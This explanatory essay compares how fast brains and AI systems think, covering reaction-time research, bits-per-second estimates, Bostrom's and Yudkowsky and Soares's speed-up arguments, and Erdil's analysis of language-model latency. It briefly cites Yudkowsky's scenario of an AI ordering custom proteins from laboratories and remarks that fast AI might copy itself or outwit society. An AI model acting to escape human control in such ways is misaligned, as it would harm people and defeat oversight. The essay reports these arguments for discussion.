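# How fast AI can think compared with a human brain, and how much it can work out in a human reaction time

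## Neurons, transistors and human reaction time

Transistors, the switches in a computer chip, change state millions of times faster than neurons, the nerve cells of a brain, can fire. Some writers conclude that an artificial intelligence (AI) could do minutes or even days of thinking in the time a person takes to react to a single event, and one version of the claim puts the speed advantage at 10,000-fold. Others reply that a chip's switching rate is a poor guide to how fast a program completes steps of thought. A third group argues that even a very fast thinker would soon have to wait for sensors and motors.

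In a simple laboratory task, a person rests a finger on a button and presses it when a light comes on. About a quarter of a second, or 250 milliseconds (ms), passes between the light and the start of the press. Psychologists call this interval the reaction time. An ordinary processor's clock, its timing signal, ticks about three billion times a second, or about 750 million times in that interval. How much thinking that allows depends on what a step of thinking consists of. The human side is easier to start with because experimenters have broken the reaction time into parts.

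### Where the quarter-second goes

Light that reaches the retina first sets off a chain of chemical reactions, which is slow by the standards of the nervous system. The signal then crosses several layers of cells before it leaves the eye. Electrodes on the scalp pick up the first response of the visual cortex, at the back of the head, some 50 to 60 ms after the flash. (People react to a sound some tens of milliseconds sooner than to a light, largely because the ear converts its signal faster.)

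Researchers can separately time the last part of a reaction, from the brain to the finger. A magnetic pulse over the part of the cortex that controls movement produces an electrical response in a hand muscle about 20 ms later, and the signal spends most of that time travelling down the spinal cord and the arm. The muscle then takes another 30 to 50 ms to build up enough force to move a finger.

Together the eye, the nerve and the muscle take 100 to 130 ms. The remaining 120 to 150 ms covers noticing that the light has come on and releasing the movement. These are round textbook values, and actual times vary with the brightness of the light and the person's age and alertness. The 120 to 150 ms is only what is left after subtracting the other times from the total reaction time.

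Pressing one button for one light involves almost no choice, but with several lights and a button for each, people take longer to react. *Artificial Stupidity*, a paper on the human limits that designers might build into machines, describes this pattern as Hick's law. The time to choose rises linearly with the entropy of the alternatives, which measures uncertainty in bits. Two equally likely alternatives make one bit, four make two and eight make three, so going from four lights to eight adds as much time as going from two to four. The Caltech neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, put the rate in such experiments at about 5 bits a second, or roughly 200 ms a bit.

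People also react more slowly to less predictable signals, even when the buttons stay the same. In *Human information processing in complex networks* (Lynn, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2019), volunteers saw a row of five squares with one or two in red, making 15 possible patterns, and had to press the matching keys. Each volunteer saw 1,500 patterns in a row, and the order followed a hidden map on which each pattern could lead only to certain others, all equally likely. A pattern with two possible successors leaves one bit of uncertainty about what comes next, and one with eight leaves three bits. Across 177 people, each extra bit added 32 ms to reaction time and raised errors by 0.3%. Reactions therefore took about 64 ms longer after an eight-way pattern than after a two-way one, a quarter of a simple reaction time. A straight line fits the results almost perfectly, with a correlation of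 0.99, but those results are averages over many people and key presses.

The difference between 32 ms a bit here and 200 ms there is probably due in part to the red squares, which showed the volunteers exactly which keys to press, so a good guess gave them only a head start. The guesses were also imperfect. Even when every pattern had exactly four successors and the true odds never varied, people were slower on steps that led from one cluster of patterns to another. Lynn and colleagues attribute this to people averaging over what tends to follow within several steps, which makes a jump to another cluster feel less likely than it is. Only 10% of the volunteers seemed to hold the exact odds in mind.

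Human reaction time therefore varies with the situation. A person needs a quarter of a second to react when the signal is simple, the response is ready and only the timing is unexpected.

### Firing rates and clock rates

A neuron signals by firing spikes, electrical pulses about a millisecond long. It needs a short recovery after each one, which limits it to several hundred spikes a second, or around a thousand in the fastest cells. Most neurons never come near that limit. Zheng and Meister give an average of a few spikes a second in the cortex of mammals, and about 50 a second for the cells that carry the eye's output when they are strongly stimulated. The timing of a spike also carries information, so firing rate somewhat understates what neurons can signal. For example, a single fibre of the optic nerve can signal when the feature it responds to appears with a precision of 1 ms.

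A transistor in a modern chip switches within picoseconds, or trillionths of a second. The chip's clock is much slower, at a few billion ticks a second, because a signal has to pass through a whole chain of transistors and settle within each tick. The chip's speed advantage over a neuron depends on which rates are compared. Three billion ticks a second is a billion times the rate of a neuron firing three spikes a second. The ratio falls to about three million when the clock is compared with a neuron's maximum firing rate, or with the 1 ms precision of a spike. This comparison is fairer because it uses the fastest pace of each device.

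Signals also take time to travel, at speeds ranging from about one metre a second in thin bare nerve fibres to around 100 metres a second in thick insulated ones. Cosmic Shambles' *Brain Yapping*, a popular blog post, uses an average of 60 metres a second and estimates that a signal could cross a 16-centimetre brain about 400 times a second, or once every 2.5 ms. Many fibres inside the brain are thinner and slower than that. *Towards Generalizing the Information Theory for Neural Communication* puts the speed of electrical pulses in a cable at about two-thirds of the speed of light. That is some three million times faster than 60 metres a second, and would carry a pulse across the same 16 centimetres in under a nanosecond. The very fine wires on a chip are slower than a cable, but still far faster than nerve fibres.

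Muscle speed is a plausible reason why brains never got faster. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026), an essay on brain implants, draws this explanation from work by the neuroscientist György Buzsáki and his colleagues. Mammalian brains grew several thousandfold in volume over evolution, yet the rhythms of their electrical activity kept nearly the same frequencies, perhaps because a few thick, fast fibres made up for the longer distances. Buzsáki suggests that muscles determine this timing. The proteins that make muscles contract are much alike in all mammals, and commands that arrived far faster than muscles could use them would have been of little benefit to an animal.

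### Steps in a row and steps side by side

None of these ratios gives the time a task takes, because some tasks can be divided up more than others. A serial step is an operation that cannot start until the previous one has finished. For example, bread dough has to rise before it goes into the oven, and a second baker does not make it rise sooner. Parallelism means doing many operations at once, which is possible when none needs another's result, as when ten people peel a sack of potatoes.

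Latency is how long one result takes to arrive. A car ferry that takes an hour to cross has a latency of an hour. Throughput is how much work gets done per unit of time, counting everything done in parallel. If a motorway toll station opens ten more booths, many more cars get through per minute, but each driver still spends as long at the window. Adding hardware easily raises throughput, but it reduces latency only where the work splits into independent parts.

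The brain uses both parallel and serial processing. Zheng and Meister describe the early stages of vision as massively parallel: the retina sends a million output signals, each computed locally, to some 10,000 modules in the visual cortex, and each module uses about 100,000 neurons to analyse its own small patch of the scene. Deliberate thought appears to be serial. People who face two tasks at once show a delay, the psychological refractory period, before they can begin the second. Chess grandmasters consider candidate moves one at a time, although a player who could explore a thousand lines together would have a huge advantage. Meister told Scientific American that the reason for this restriction is "a deep mystery that almost nothing is known about."

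In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard, in *Connectionist Models and Their Properties*, turned the slowness of neurons into a constraint on theories of the mind. A neuron needs a few milliseconds to gather its inputs, fire and affect the next cell. People perform quite complicated acts, such as recognising a face or a word, within a few hundred milliseconds. Take half a second for the whole response and 5 ms for each neural step:

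500 ms ÷ 5 ms = 100 steps

The brain can perform at most about a hundred sequential steps between stimulus and response, however many neurons work in parallel. This limit became known as the hundred-step rule. A conventional computer program, which executes one instruction after another, can do very little in a hundred instructions. Feldman and Ballard used this contrast to argue for models of the mind built from many simple units working in parallel. Some writers go further and infer that, in so few steps, the brain can do little except retrieve stored answers.

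A button press leaves time for even fewer steps. A 250 ms reaction has room for 50 steps of 5 ms, and the 120 to 150 ms left for noticing and deciding has room for 24 to 30. These counts are approximate. A neuron that has to add up several incoming spikes takes longer than 5 ms, which lowers the count, while the branches of a single neuron can combine inputs locally, which puts more work into each step. But the estimate would have to be off by a factor of 10,000 for a hundred steps to become a million.

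The rule limits how many steps the brain can take in sequence, but barely limits the total amount of work it can do. Caltech's *Thinking Slowly* puts the number of neurons in the brain at over 85 billion. If only ten billion of them fire at three spikes a second, they produce 7.5 billion spikes within one reaction time. A processor core that ticks 750 million times in the same interval takes far more steps in sequence, but does far less in each one. Comparing 750 million ticks with 50 neural steps and calling the machine 15 million times faster wrongly treats a tick and a neural step as the same amount of thinking.

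### Ten bits a second

Zheng and Meister approach human speed from the output side. They ask how many different actions a person could have taken in a given time, leaving out variations that make no difference to the task, and express the answer in bits per second. Their standard case is a fast typist, who manages 120 words a minute:

2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

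The last factor is small, even though a keyboard has dozens of keys, because English is predictable and a reader can often guess the next letter. Typists rely on that predictability, and they slow down sharply when they have to copy random letters. The force of each keystroke doesn't count because it doesn't change the text. Meister explained the result another way to The Transmitter. In the next second, the typist could produce about 1,000 different strings of letters, and a choice among 1,000 is worth about 10 bits.

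Slow fingers do not explain the figure. In blindfolded speedcubing, a competitor studies a scrambled Rubik's cube, puts on a blindfold and then solves it. One record-holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. A cube has about 2 to the power of 65 possible arrangements, so he took in 65 bits, or 11.8 bits a second, with hardly any movement. A memory champion who learned the order of a shuffled pack of cards in 12.74 seconds reached nearly 18. The rates that Zheng and Meister collected span about a factor of ten:

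| Activity | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes | 4.9 |
| Choice-reaction experiments | about 5 |
| Tetris, top rank | about 7 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| StarCraft, professional player | 10 |
| Inspecting a cube before a blindfolded solve | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | 30–50 |
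| Speaking, 17 languages | 39 |

The figure of 10 bits a second is an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the gap between 13 for listening and 39 for speaking suggests that the result depends heavily on the method of counting. Wu, Dufford and colleagues (2016), in *The Capacity of Cognitive Control Estimated from a Perceptual Decision Making Task*, varied both the uncertainty of what people saw and the time they had to see it, and estimated a capacity of only 3 to 4 bits a second. Lam and Zénon (2021), in *Information Rate in Humans during Visuomotor Tracking*, studied people following a target by hand and found that the rate rises as the task gets harder, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed limit. None of these findings closes the gap that interests Zheng and Meister. The six million colour-sensitive cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits a second, around a hundred million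 times the typist's output, and a single cortical neuron firing at its usual low rate already transmits about 10.

Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, raised the main objection in The New York Times (2024). He said the count leaves out the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or catch itself after a trip, and that including them would make the rate vastly higher. For conscious tasks, he found the argument "pretty airtight." Paradromics, a company that makes brain implants, estimates the rate for bodily movement at about 465 bits a second, based on 14 groups of joints with ten possible positions each, sampled ten times a second. This estimate is too high, because joints move together and each posture largely predicts the one a tenth of a second later. But even if nine-tenths of it were redundant, the rest would be more than four times the typist's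 rate.

Jiang offers a way to reconcile the two. Someone turning a face of a Rubik's cube chooses only which face to turn, while trained movement routines, the spinal cord, touch and the cube's mechanics handle the rest. Zheng and Meister count the choice but not its execution. On that reading, the 10 bits per second measure how fast people update their goals. Neith reports in *The Remarkably Slow Speed of Thought* that Meister concedes the measurements cover mostly conscious processing, but knows of no proven case of much faster unconscious learning or responding. Catching oneself after a stumble seems a reasonable candidate, if someone could measure it.

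At 10 bits a second, a reaction time of 250 ms holds 2.5 bits, enough to pick one of five or six equally likely options. The bit rate of a person or a machine measures how much they decide, not how much work goes into the decision. A chess player who studies a position for ten minutes and then picks one of 30 legal moves has put out about 5 bits, less than a hundredth of a bit per second, but may have thought very hard.

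### How a language model takes its steps

Today's AI systems are mostly language models, which run chatbots such as ChatGPT and combine serial and parallel steps in their own way. A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are on average somewhat shorter than an English word. It turns each token into a long list of numbers and sends the list through a stack of layers, several dozen to somewhat more than a hundred in large models. Each layer transforms the numbers using values fixed during training and mixes in information from earlier tokens. Most of the arithmetic within a layer can run in parallel, but each layer needs the output of the one before it. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass, and it produces a probability for every token that could come next. The system picks one, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The model can process existing text,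 such as a user's question, in a single pass, but in ordinary generation each new token needs its own pass. A reply of 200 tokens therefore takes 200 passes, one after another, and adding a second chip shortens the wait only if it makes each pass faster.

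## The case that computers could think thousands of times faster

Estimates that give AI a speed advantage of 10,000-fold or more describe what the hardware would permit if someone knew how to use it well, not how AI models run today. The small number of sequential steps in a human reaction supports these estimates. If a reaction takes about 50 neural steps of 5 ms each, a machine that took the same 50 steps at a microsecond apiece would finish in 50 microseconds, 5,000 times sooner. Brains need milliseconds for each step because of how cells work, and nothing about noticing a light or weighing a chess move seems to require steps that slow.

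### The million-fold estimate and Bostrom's ratio

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute who has long written about the dangers of AI, concluded in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008) that physics allows a brain of ordinary size and temperature to compute a million times as fast as ours. Such a brain would get through a year of thought in about 31 seconds. He based the figure on physical limits rather than on dividing a clock rate by a firing rate. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at about half a millionth of the speed of light, and each operation at a synapse, the junction between two neurons, uses more than a million times the minimum energy that thermodynamics requires.

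In one of Yudkowsky's scenarios, an AI orders custom-made proteins from laboratories and waits about a week for them. At a million-fold speed-up, that week would be more than 19,000 years of thinking, and Yudkowsky suspected that anyone with that long to think would find a faster method than waiting for a delivery. He also warned against judging the speed of a future AI by the slow pace of AI research. Physicists took years to build the first nuclear reactor, but once it was running, the processes inside it happened at the speed of nuclear reactions.

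The better-known comparison comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014), in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. Bostrom put the peak rate of neurons at about 200 spikes a second and that of a microprocessor at about two billion cycles a second, which makes the neuron "a full seven orders of magnitude slower". He was comparing components, and did not claim that a machine would think ten million times faster. He concluded that the brain cannot quickly do anything that needs a long chain of sequential operations, as many of the most useful algorithms in computer science do. He expected large gains from a mind that combined the brain's parallel pattern-matching with fast serial processing.

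Bostrom also argued that an electronic mind could grow very large before internal delays slowed it to the pace of a brain. Suppose any two parts of a mind must be able to exchange a message and a reply within 10 ms. If signals travel at 120 metres a second, the top speed of a nerve fibre, the mind has to fit into 0.11 cubic metres, roughly the volume of a small refrigerator. If they travel at the speed of light, it could be as big as a dwarf planet.

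### The sum in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of the same institute, returned to the subject in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). There they argued that on modern hardware "human-quality thinking could be emulated 10,000 times faster". The sum has two steps:

1,000,000,000 switches per second ÷ 1,000 switches per spike = 1,000,000 spikes' worth of work per second

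1,000,000 ÷ 100 spikes per second in a fast neuron = 10,000

The billion is far below what a single transistor can manage and close to the clock rate of a large AI chip. A chain of transistors can switch one after another during a single clock tick, so if "switch" is taken to mean "tick", each of the thousand operations could be something like a small addition.

The argument depends mostly on the figure of a thousand, which Yudkowsky and Soares explain in *How smart could a superintelligence get?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It. They begin with a deliberately crude brain in which every neuron is either firing or silent at each moment. Engineers could store that pattern in transistors and wire up circuits that turn each pattern into the next. The device would run at transistor speed, but Yudkowsky and Soares concede that it probably could not do a brain's work, because real spikes rise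 and fade at different rates and a brain with fixed wiring could not learn.

So Yudkowsky and Soares make assumptions they call "very generous". They suppose that hundreds of transistors represent the state of one neuron, and that these have to change 1,000 times in a row during every spike, because the spike meets 999 other influences along its path and each one alters the effect of the next. Even then, the transistors would get through 10,000 spikes in the time a neuron takes for one.

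The allowance covers only what a spike does once it is under way, not the computation that decides whether a neuron fires. According to the paper, there is no agreed figure for that computation, but it would be surprising if it needed well over a thousand switches in series. If it did take another thousand, each spike would take 2,000 switches and the advantage would drop to 5,000-fold.

The last factor, 100 spikes a second, is the easiest to check, and it is too low to be the maximum the website says it is. Medical Xpress' *The fastest neurons in the brain* (2014) reports that auditory nerve cells can follow a sound at up to 1,000 spikes a second for a short while, and that some brainstem cells that steady the eyes sustain more than half that rate for much longer. Using 1,000 spikes a second would reduce the advantage to 1,000-fold. The average rate, however, is far below 100. AI Impacts'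 *Neuron firing rates in humans* (2015) gives a best guess of 0.1 to 2 spikes a second, partly because electrodes tend to miss the roughly 90% of neurons that are nearly silent. Using one spike a second would raise the advantage to a million-fold.

The time for one neural step is a better measure of how fast a brain moves between steps of thought than either extreme of firing rate. A neuron that fires once a second can still respond to its inputs within milliseconds when it does fire, and a few very fast cells in the ear do not determine how fast a person reasons. If each step takes 5 ms, the brain takes 200 steps a second, and the calculation gives a speedup of 5,000 times. A hundred steps a second is therefore a defensible round number, even though the reason given for it is mistaken.

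Yudkowsky and Soares use today's transistors as a lower bound on what is physically possible, not to forecast what engineers will build or to describe existing AI. They claim more broadly that physics permits minds "tens of thousands (if not millions or billions) of times faster than humans", which would also not need to sleep and could copy themselves.

### From ratios to thinking time

Multiplying a stretch of clock time by the speed-up gives what these writers call subjective time, the time a person would need for the same amount of thinking. For one human reaction at the 10,000-fold rate:

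0.25 seconds × 10,000 = 2,500 seconds, or about 42 minutes

| Speed-up | Thinking time in a 250 ms reaction | Thinking time in one second |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 minutes | 17 minutes |
| 5,000 | 21 minutes | 1.4 hours |
| 10,000 | 42 minutes | 2.8 hours |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 11.6 days |

A five-second remark would seem to last almost 14 hours to a mind running at the 10,000-fold rate, and about two months to one running at the million-fold rate.

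The conversion assumes a mind that differs from a person's only in speed, so it measures the length of the thinking but not its quality. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge made this point in 1993, in a passage quoted in Yudkowsky's chapter, when he asked whether a dog's mind run at very high speed for a thousand years would ever reach a human insight. Vinge expected a truly superhuman mind to differ from ours in more than clock speed. The table also counts the entire quarter-second as thinking time, leaving none for receiving the signal or starting to act.

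### What counts as the work of one spike

Readers of the book disagreed sharply about the calculation in an online discussion, mostly over the figure of a thousand operations, which critics thought was far too low. A neuron has something like a thousand synapses, so even one arithmetic operation per synapse would make a thousand operations per spike, and each arithmetic operation takes many transistor flips. By this reasoning, the true number is well over a thousand and might be in the billions. One participant went further and suggested that the biological counterpart of a transistor is a protein binding to another molecule, which would mean that every spike involves an immense number of switches.

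The defenders answered that the critics were counting the wrong thing, because the thousand refers to operations in a row, and any number of transistors can take part in each. A circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers contains about 20,000 transistors but delivers its answer in about eight ticks, so a thousand ticks are enough for 125 multiplications in a row. Adding a thousand inputs takes ten rounds, because circuits can add them in pairs, then add the results in pairs, and so on until they reach the total.

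The strength of this reply depends on how much of the work behind each spike can be done in parallel. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, has published estimates of the arithmetic needed to match the brain. One, based on what neurons and synapses do, ranges from 10 trillion to 100,000 trillion operations a second. If 85 billion neurons each fire about once a second, that is between a hundred and a million operations per spike. Even a million numbers can be added in 20 rounds if each round adds them in pairs, all at the same time. So the critics may well be right about the amount of work, and it may still fit into a thousand ticks, as the defenders say, if there are enough circuits.

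The successive steps of a simulation are harder to run in parallel, because each needs the result of the last. Detailed simulations of a neuron typically advance a few hundredths of a millisecond at a time. At 0.025 ms a step, simulating 10 ms takes 400 steps. If each step took 50 ticks, a spike would take 20,000 ticks and the advantage would fall to 500-fold. Yudkowsky and Soares say explicitly that they mean the abstract work of thinking, not a simulation this faithful, and they expect it to need much less computation. Whether thinking can do without the fine detail of neurons is an open question, and it affects the speed estimate more than anything about transistors does.

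One critic did the calculation for Nvidia's H100 chip, using 7,000 neurons, each connected to all the others. The critic treated one round of firing as the multiplication of two grids of 7,000 by 7,000 numbers. The chip needs about a millisecond for this, or a million clock ticks, which the critic offered as evidence that doing it in a thousand ticks was hopeless. But the neurons take 10 ms, so the chip is ten times faster even on the critic's own figures. Another participant pointed out that the calculation was also too large. One pattern of firing is a single row of 7,000 numbers, which cuts the arithmetic by a factor of 7,000, though the chip still has to fetch 49 million connection strengths from memory.

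By Open Philanthropy's range, running a whole brain 10,000 times faster would take between 10^17 and 10^21 operations a second. On the critic's figures, an H100 performs a little under 10^15, so this would take roughly a hundred to a million of them. They would also have to work as one machine and finish each neural step within about a microsecond. Light travels 300 metres in that time, so this is physically possible. Buying enough H100s would provide the throughput, but achieving the latency would require hardware designed for the purpose.

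The argument changed some opinions. One participant who had called the claim utterly false withdrew the objection. Another disagreed with the withdrawal, but then granted that a large cluster might far outpace people in serial speed. He doubted that this would be enough to outwit human society, since a single chip costs about as much to run as a person and has only about as many transistors as a brain has neurons. Someone else blamed the phrase "modern hardware", saying that the calculation is at least arguable if the phrase means modern transistors, but that the claim is plainly false if it means the AI chips and language models now in use. Erdil's *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* disputes the claim under the second reading.

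Another defence compares power instead of spikes. By one rough estimate in the same discussion, silicon has about 10,000 times the power density of brain tissue. On this argument, biology forces the brain to run far slower than its design would allow. The reply was that brains are slow because running slowly saves energy, and that on about 20 watts a very large memory running slowly does more than a small one running fast. Jacob Cannell, whose view appears in the discussion of *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom*, accepts that digital computers are a million times faster than the brain but denies that this favours a superintelligence. He thinks an artificial brain built from comparable chips and running at the same speed would nearly keep pace with any superintelligence that had only ordinary hardware. His argument compares machines with one another, so it doesn't narrow the gap in speed between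 machines and people. One reader replied that a superintelligence could build a brain the size of a factory.

### How far text generation is from its limits

The essayist Gwern Branwen looks at the speed of language models in *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* (2025). He starts with a demonstration on chips from Cerebras, which builds processors for fast text generation. A version of Meta's Llama model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers set during training) wrote 1,500 tokens a second and finished a programming task in about 1,500 ms. Gwern thinks this time could be much shorter and lists ten ways to reduce it.

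The time a model takes to answer is roughly the number of passes, times the number of layers per pass, times the time per layer. Several of his proposed speedups reduce the number of passes. Programming languages designed for models could be extremely terse and have huge libraries of ready-made functions, so that a whole program fits into a handful of tokens. Models could use a larger vocabulary to write their reasoning in fewer words, or they could reason without words by carrying lists of numbers from one pass to the next. Engineers could then train the model to compress that wordless reasoning into a few passes.

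Other methods shorten each pass. A model can stop partway through its layers when the answer is already clear. Engineers can merge several layers into one wide layer, remove slow components, store the model's numbers less precisely, or train a small model to imitate a large one. In the most extreme version, an optimisation process would compress the whole model into a network of logic gates with no distinct layers.

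The rest concern the hardware. Better cooling lets chips run at higher clock rates, and a chip built for a single model could have the model's numbers permanently wired into its circuits. Gwern quotes the programmer John Carmack, who imagines a tightly packed supercomputer giving off a gigawatt of heat in a swimming pool of coolant. The last item on the list is computing with light instead of electric currents.

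Gwern wouldn't be surprised if these changes together cut the task from 1,500 ms to about 10 ms, a 150-fold gain. At the demonstration's speed, 10 ms is enough for only 15 tokens, so reaching that time would require much shorter programs as well as much faster passes. His estimate also assumes that the speedups multiply, but some of them overlap, since engineers can prune less from a model they have already pruned heavily. Compressing a model usually makes it less capable, too. To compensate, Gwern suggests running ten copies in parallel and having another pick the best result, which he thinks could match a model ten times larger. Nobody has tried the whole combination, and he doubts that anyone would ever need complicated programs written in milliseconds.

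If a programmer needed five minutes for the same task, the demonstration would already be 200 times faster. A 10 ms version would be 30,000 times faster and could write 25 such programs in a row in one human reaction time. That puts Gwern's guess in the same range as Yudkowsky and Soares's 10,000, though he reaches it without reference to neurons. "There is no law of nature that human thought is a natural speed limit," he writes, and he suggests picturing a fast AI as a virtual-reality headset, which redraws an entire scene every 10 ms on battery power.

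His last argument, about the value of speed, draws on control theory, the study of how to steer a system. A controller can be fast, precise or intelligent, and each quality can partly make up for a lack of the others. A crude robot arm can do startling things if its controller corrects it every millisecond. A robot hand with a high-speed camera can win every round of rock-paper-scissors without any strategy, by seeing which shape the human hand is forming and playing the one that beats it. In high-frequency trading, a lead of a nanosecond may win most of the trades. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft, could beat people through superhuman control of individual units, so researchers tried to limit its speed to make the contest about strategy. Gwern allows that substituting one quality for another works less well at the extremes. A somewhat smarter program can make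 up for a lot of slowness in a robot hand.

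## The case that clock rate says little about thinking speed

The graphics processors (GPUs) that run most large AI models complete about one clock cycle per nanosecond, but no useful piece of a model's work fits into one cycle. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, based an objection on this in *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* (January 2024). He added up the delays between a clock cycle and a token on Nvidia's A100 chip and got about 50 tokens a second. At that rate, a model produces about 12 tokens, or nine words, in a human reaction time. The 10,000-fold estimate would give it 42 minutes of thought in the same time.

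### From a tick to a token

A chip has to fetch a number from memory before using it. GPUs keep small amounts of data in caches, which are fast memories on the chip itself. Erdil put the delay at about 30 ticks for the nearest cache and 200 to 350 for the larger one behind it. *Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) later reported similar delays for the A100's caches, with 33 ticks for the nearest and about 203 to 408 for the larger one. Reaching main memory, which holds most of a large model's parameters, takes 566 ticks on the A100 and 656 on the newer H800.

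Most of a model's work consists of multiplying matrices, which are grids of numbers. Each multiplication involves many memory reads, and the chip also needs time to set up the program that performs it. Because of these delays, an A100 takes at least about 4.5 microseconds to multiply even the smallest matrices. At 1.41 billion ticks a second, that is more than 6,000 ticks. Small matrices also leave most of the chip's arithmetic circuits idle. Matrices large enough to keep the circuits reasonably busy take at least 100 microseconds to multiply, or 141,000 ticks.

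Erdil took a typical large model to have about 100 layers, each with at least two multiplications that have to happen one after the other:

100 layers × 2 multiplications × 100 microseconds = 20 ms per token

1 second ÷ 20 ms = 50 tokens per second

Erdil assumed a design in which the two halves of each layer run side by side. In the more common design they run in sequence, which roughly doubles the number of steps. Most adults read four or five words a second, so a model running at 50 tokens a second is about eight times faster, though Erdil described that rate as not far from human reading speed.

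The limit applies to a single text. A chip can work on many people's requests during the same 20 ms, so its total output may be far higher than 50 tokens a second.

### Counting the brain's operations

Erdil also compared how much arithmetic the brain and the models do. He assumed the brain does the equivalent of about 10^15 operations a second, roughly what Nvidia's H100 chip can do, but on 20 watts instead of 700. One forward pass of a leading model in early 2024 probably took between 10^11 and 10^12 operations, so the brain's capacity would be enough to run such a model at 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second, well above its actual speed of 50. Erdil concluded that the models of the time did not think faster than people in any meaningful sense.

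This comparison sets the brain's throughput against the model's latency. If a neural step takes 5 ms, a brain that worked through the same 200 steps in order would need a second for each token. It could reach 1,000 tokens a second only by working on a thousand texts at once. But if the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, it takes few steps and performs about 5 × 10^12 operations in each, which is more than a model performs in the entire forward pass for a token. That supports Erdil's broader point that counting steps is not enough to compare thinking speeds, though nobody knows how much of the brain's work in each step contributes to thinking.

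The figure of 10^15 is also very uncertain. It matches the central guess in Carlsmith's *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020), the study behind Open Philanthropy's estimates. Carlsmith's main method starts from the brain's 10^14 to 10^15 synapses. If neurons fire 0.1 to 1 times a second, synapses receive about 10^13 to 10^15 spikes a second in total. Allowing 1 to 100 operations for each spike received gives Open Philanthropy's range of 10^13 to 10^17 operations a second.

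Other methods give different ranges. Carlsmith started with the computation used by a network that recognises images about as well as people do, guessed what share of the brain does similar work, and scaled up to get a range of 10^13 to 3 × 10^17. Scaling up from networks that predict the output of the retina gave 10^16 to 10^20. Carlsmith thought it more likely than not that 10^15 is enough to match the brain at its tasks, given the right software, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed at under 10%. Using the main range of 10^13 to 10^17 widens Erdil's estimate from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens a second to between ten and a million.

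Carlsmith also avoided calling any of these numbers the brain's equivalent in operations. An engineer can work out how many bricks would be enough to replace a steel bridge with a brick one, but the steel bridge contains no bricks. In the comments on *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, one reader similarly objected that a chip's rating counts results a user can get out of it, whereas the brain's figure counts what might be going on inside, and some other process might produce the same thoughts with far less computation. Erdil replied that future chips may be able to run only one particular network, much as a brain does, and that counting their operations would still make sense because a neural network's abilities depend closely on how much computation goes into training and running it.

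This is why Erdil prefers throughput as a measure of thinking speed. Eight billion people, each doing 10^15 operations a second, do 8 × 10^24 a second in total. If all the world's AI systems together did many times that, he would accept that AI thought had become faster than human thought in an important sense. He was interested in whether AI could speed up the course of history, which probably depends a good deal on the total amount of thinking. Throughput is much less useful for judging what fits into a quarter of a second, because eight billion people can't react to a light any sooner than one person can.

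### The price of a shorter wait

The 20 ms depends on using the chip economically. An operator who didn't mind leaving most of it idle could use small matrices and finish each multiplication in close to the minimum time:

200 multiplications × 4.5 microseconds = 0.9 ms per token

That would be about 1,100 tokens a second, or 278 in one reaction time. A matrix multiplication resembles a neural step in that both combine many inputs at once. If the two count as equal, the chip steps 50 times faster than the brain at 100 microseconds per multiplication and about 1,100 times faster at 4.5. The second figure, which comes from Erdil's own measurement, is close to the lower estimates of the speed advantage that Yudkowsky and Soares describe.

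Erdil and Schneider-Joseph (2024) explain in *Data movement limits to frontier model training* that the 4.5-microsecond figure comes from running Nvidia's standard library of matrix routines on an A100. It is not a physical limit. They also consider what would follow if engineers made the delays within and between chips ten times shorter.

A large model can't reach 0.9 ms on ordinary GPUs just by wasting capacity, however, because the chips have to read all its parameters from memory for each token. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, worked out how fast a model could run if cost were no concern. Meta's Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 billion bytes. An H100 reads about 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so it would need 42 ms to go through them once, even if it had room for them all. Splitting the model across several chips shortens the reading, but the chips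 then have to exchange partial results after every multiplication, and the exchange takes longer as more of them take part. The simplest version of Erdil's model gives these times per token:

| Number of H100s | Reading parameters | Exchanging results | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 5.2 ms | 1.2 ms | 6.4 ms |
| 26 | 1.6 ms | 2.6 ms | 4.2 ms |
| 100 | 0.4 ms | 5.8 ms | 6.2 ms |

The model runs fastest with 26 chips, at 234 tokens a second. Adding more chips makes it slower and more expensive.

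The full version adds two fixed delays, 4 microseconds to launch each program on a chip and 6.8 to start each exchange. Llama 3 has 80 layers, each with four multiplications in sequence, so these delays alone add about 3.5 ms per token. The top speed drops to 152 tokens a second, even with the parameters stored in half the space. A common way to raise it is to have a small model predict several tokens ahead and the large model check them all in one pass. Erdil calculated that, with this technique, the maximum speed is 106 tokens a second for GPT-4, based on a published account of its design, and 215 for the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3. That is 26 to 54 tokens in a human reaction time, two to four times his 2024 estimate.

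These ceilings are specific to one kind of chip and its communication software. Light travels two kilometres in 6.8 microseconds, so distance accounts for almost none of the delay in starting an exchange. Cerebras's chips ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama model at 1,500 tokens a second, about ten times the ceiling for H100s without guessing ahead. Erdil's calculation therefore explains the speed of early 2024 services fairly well, but it is a poor guide to how fast a model could run on other hardware.

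### A circuit for every connection

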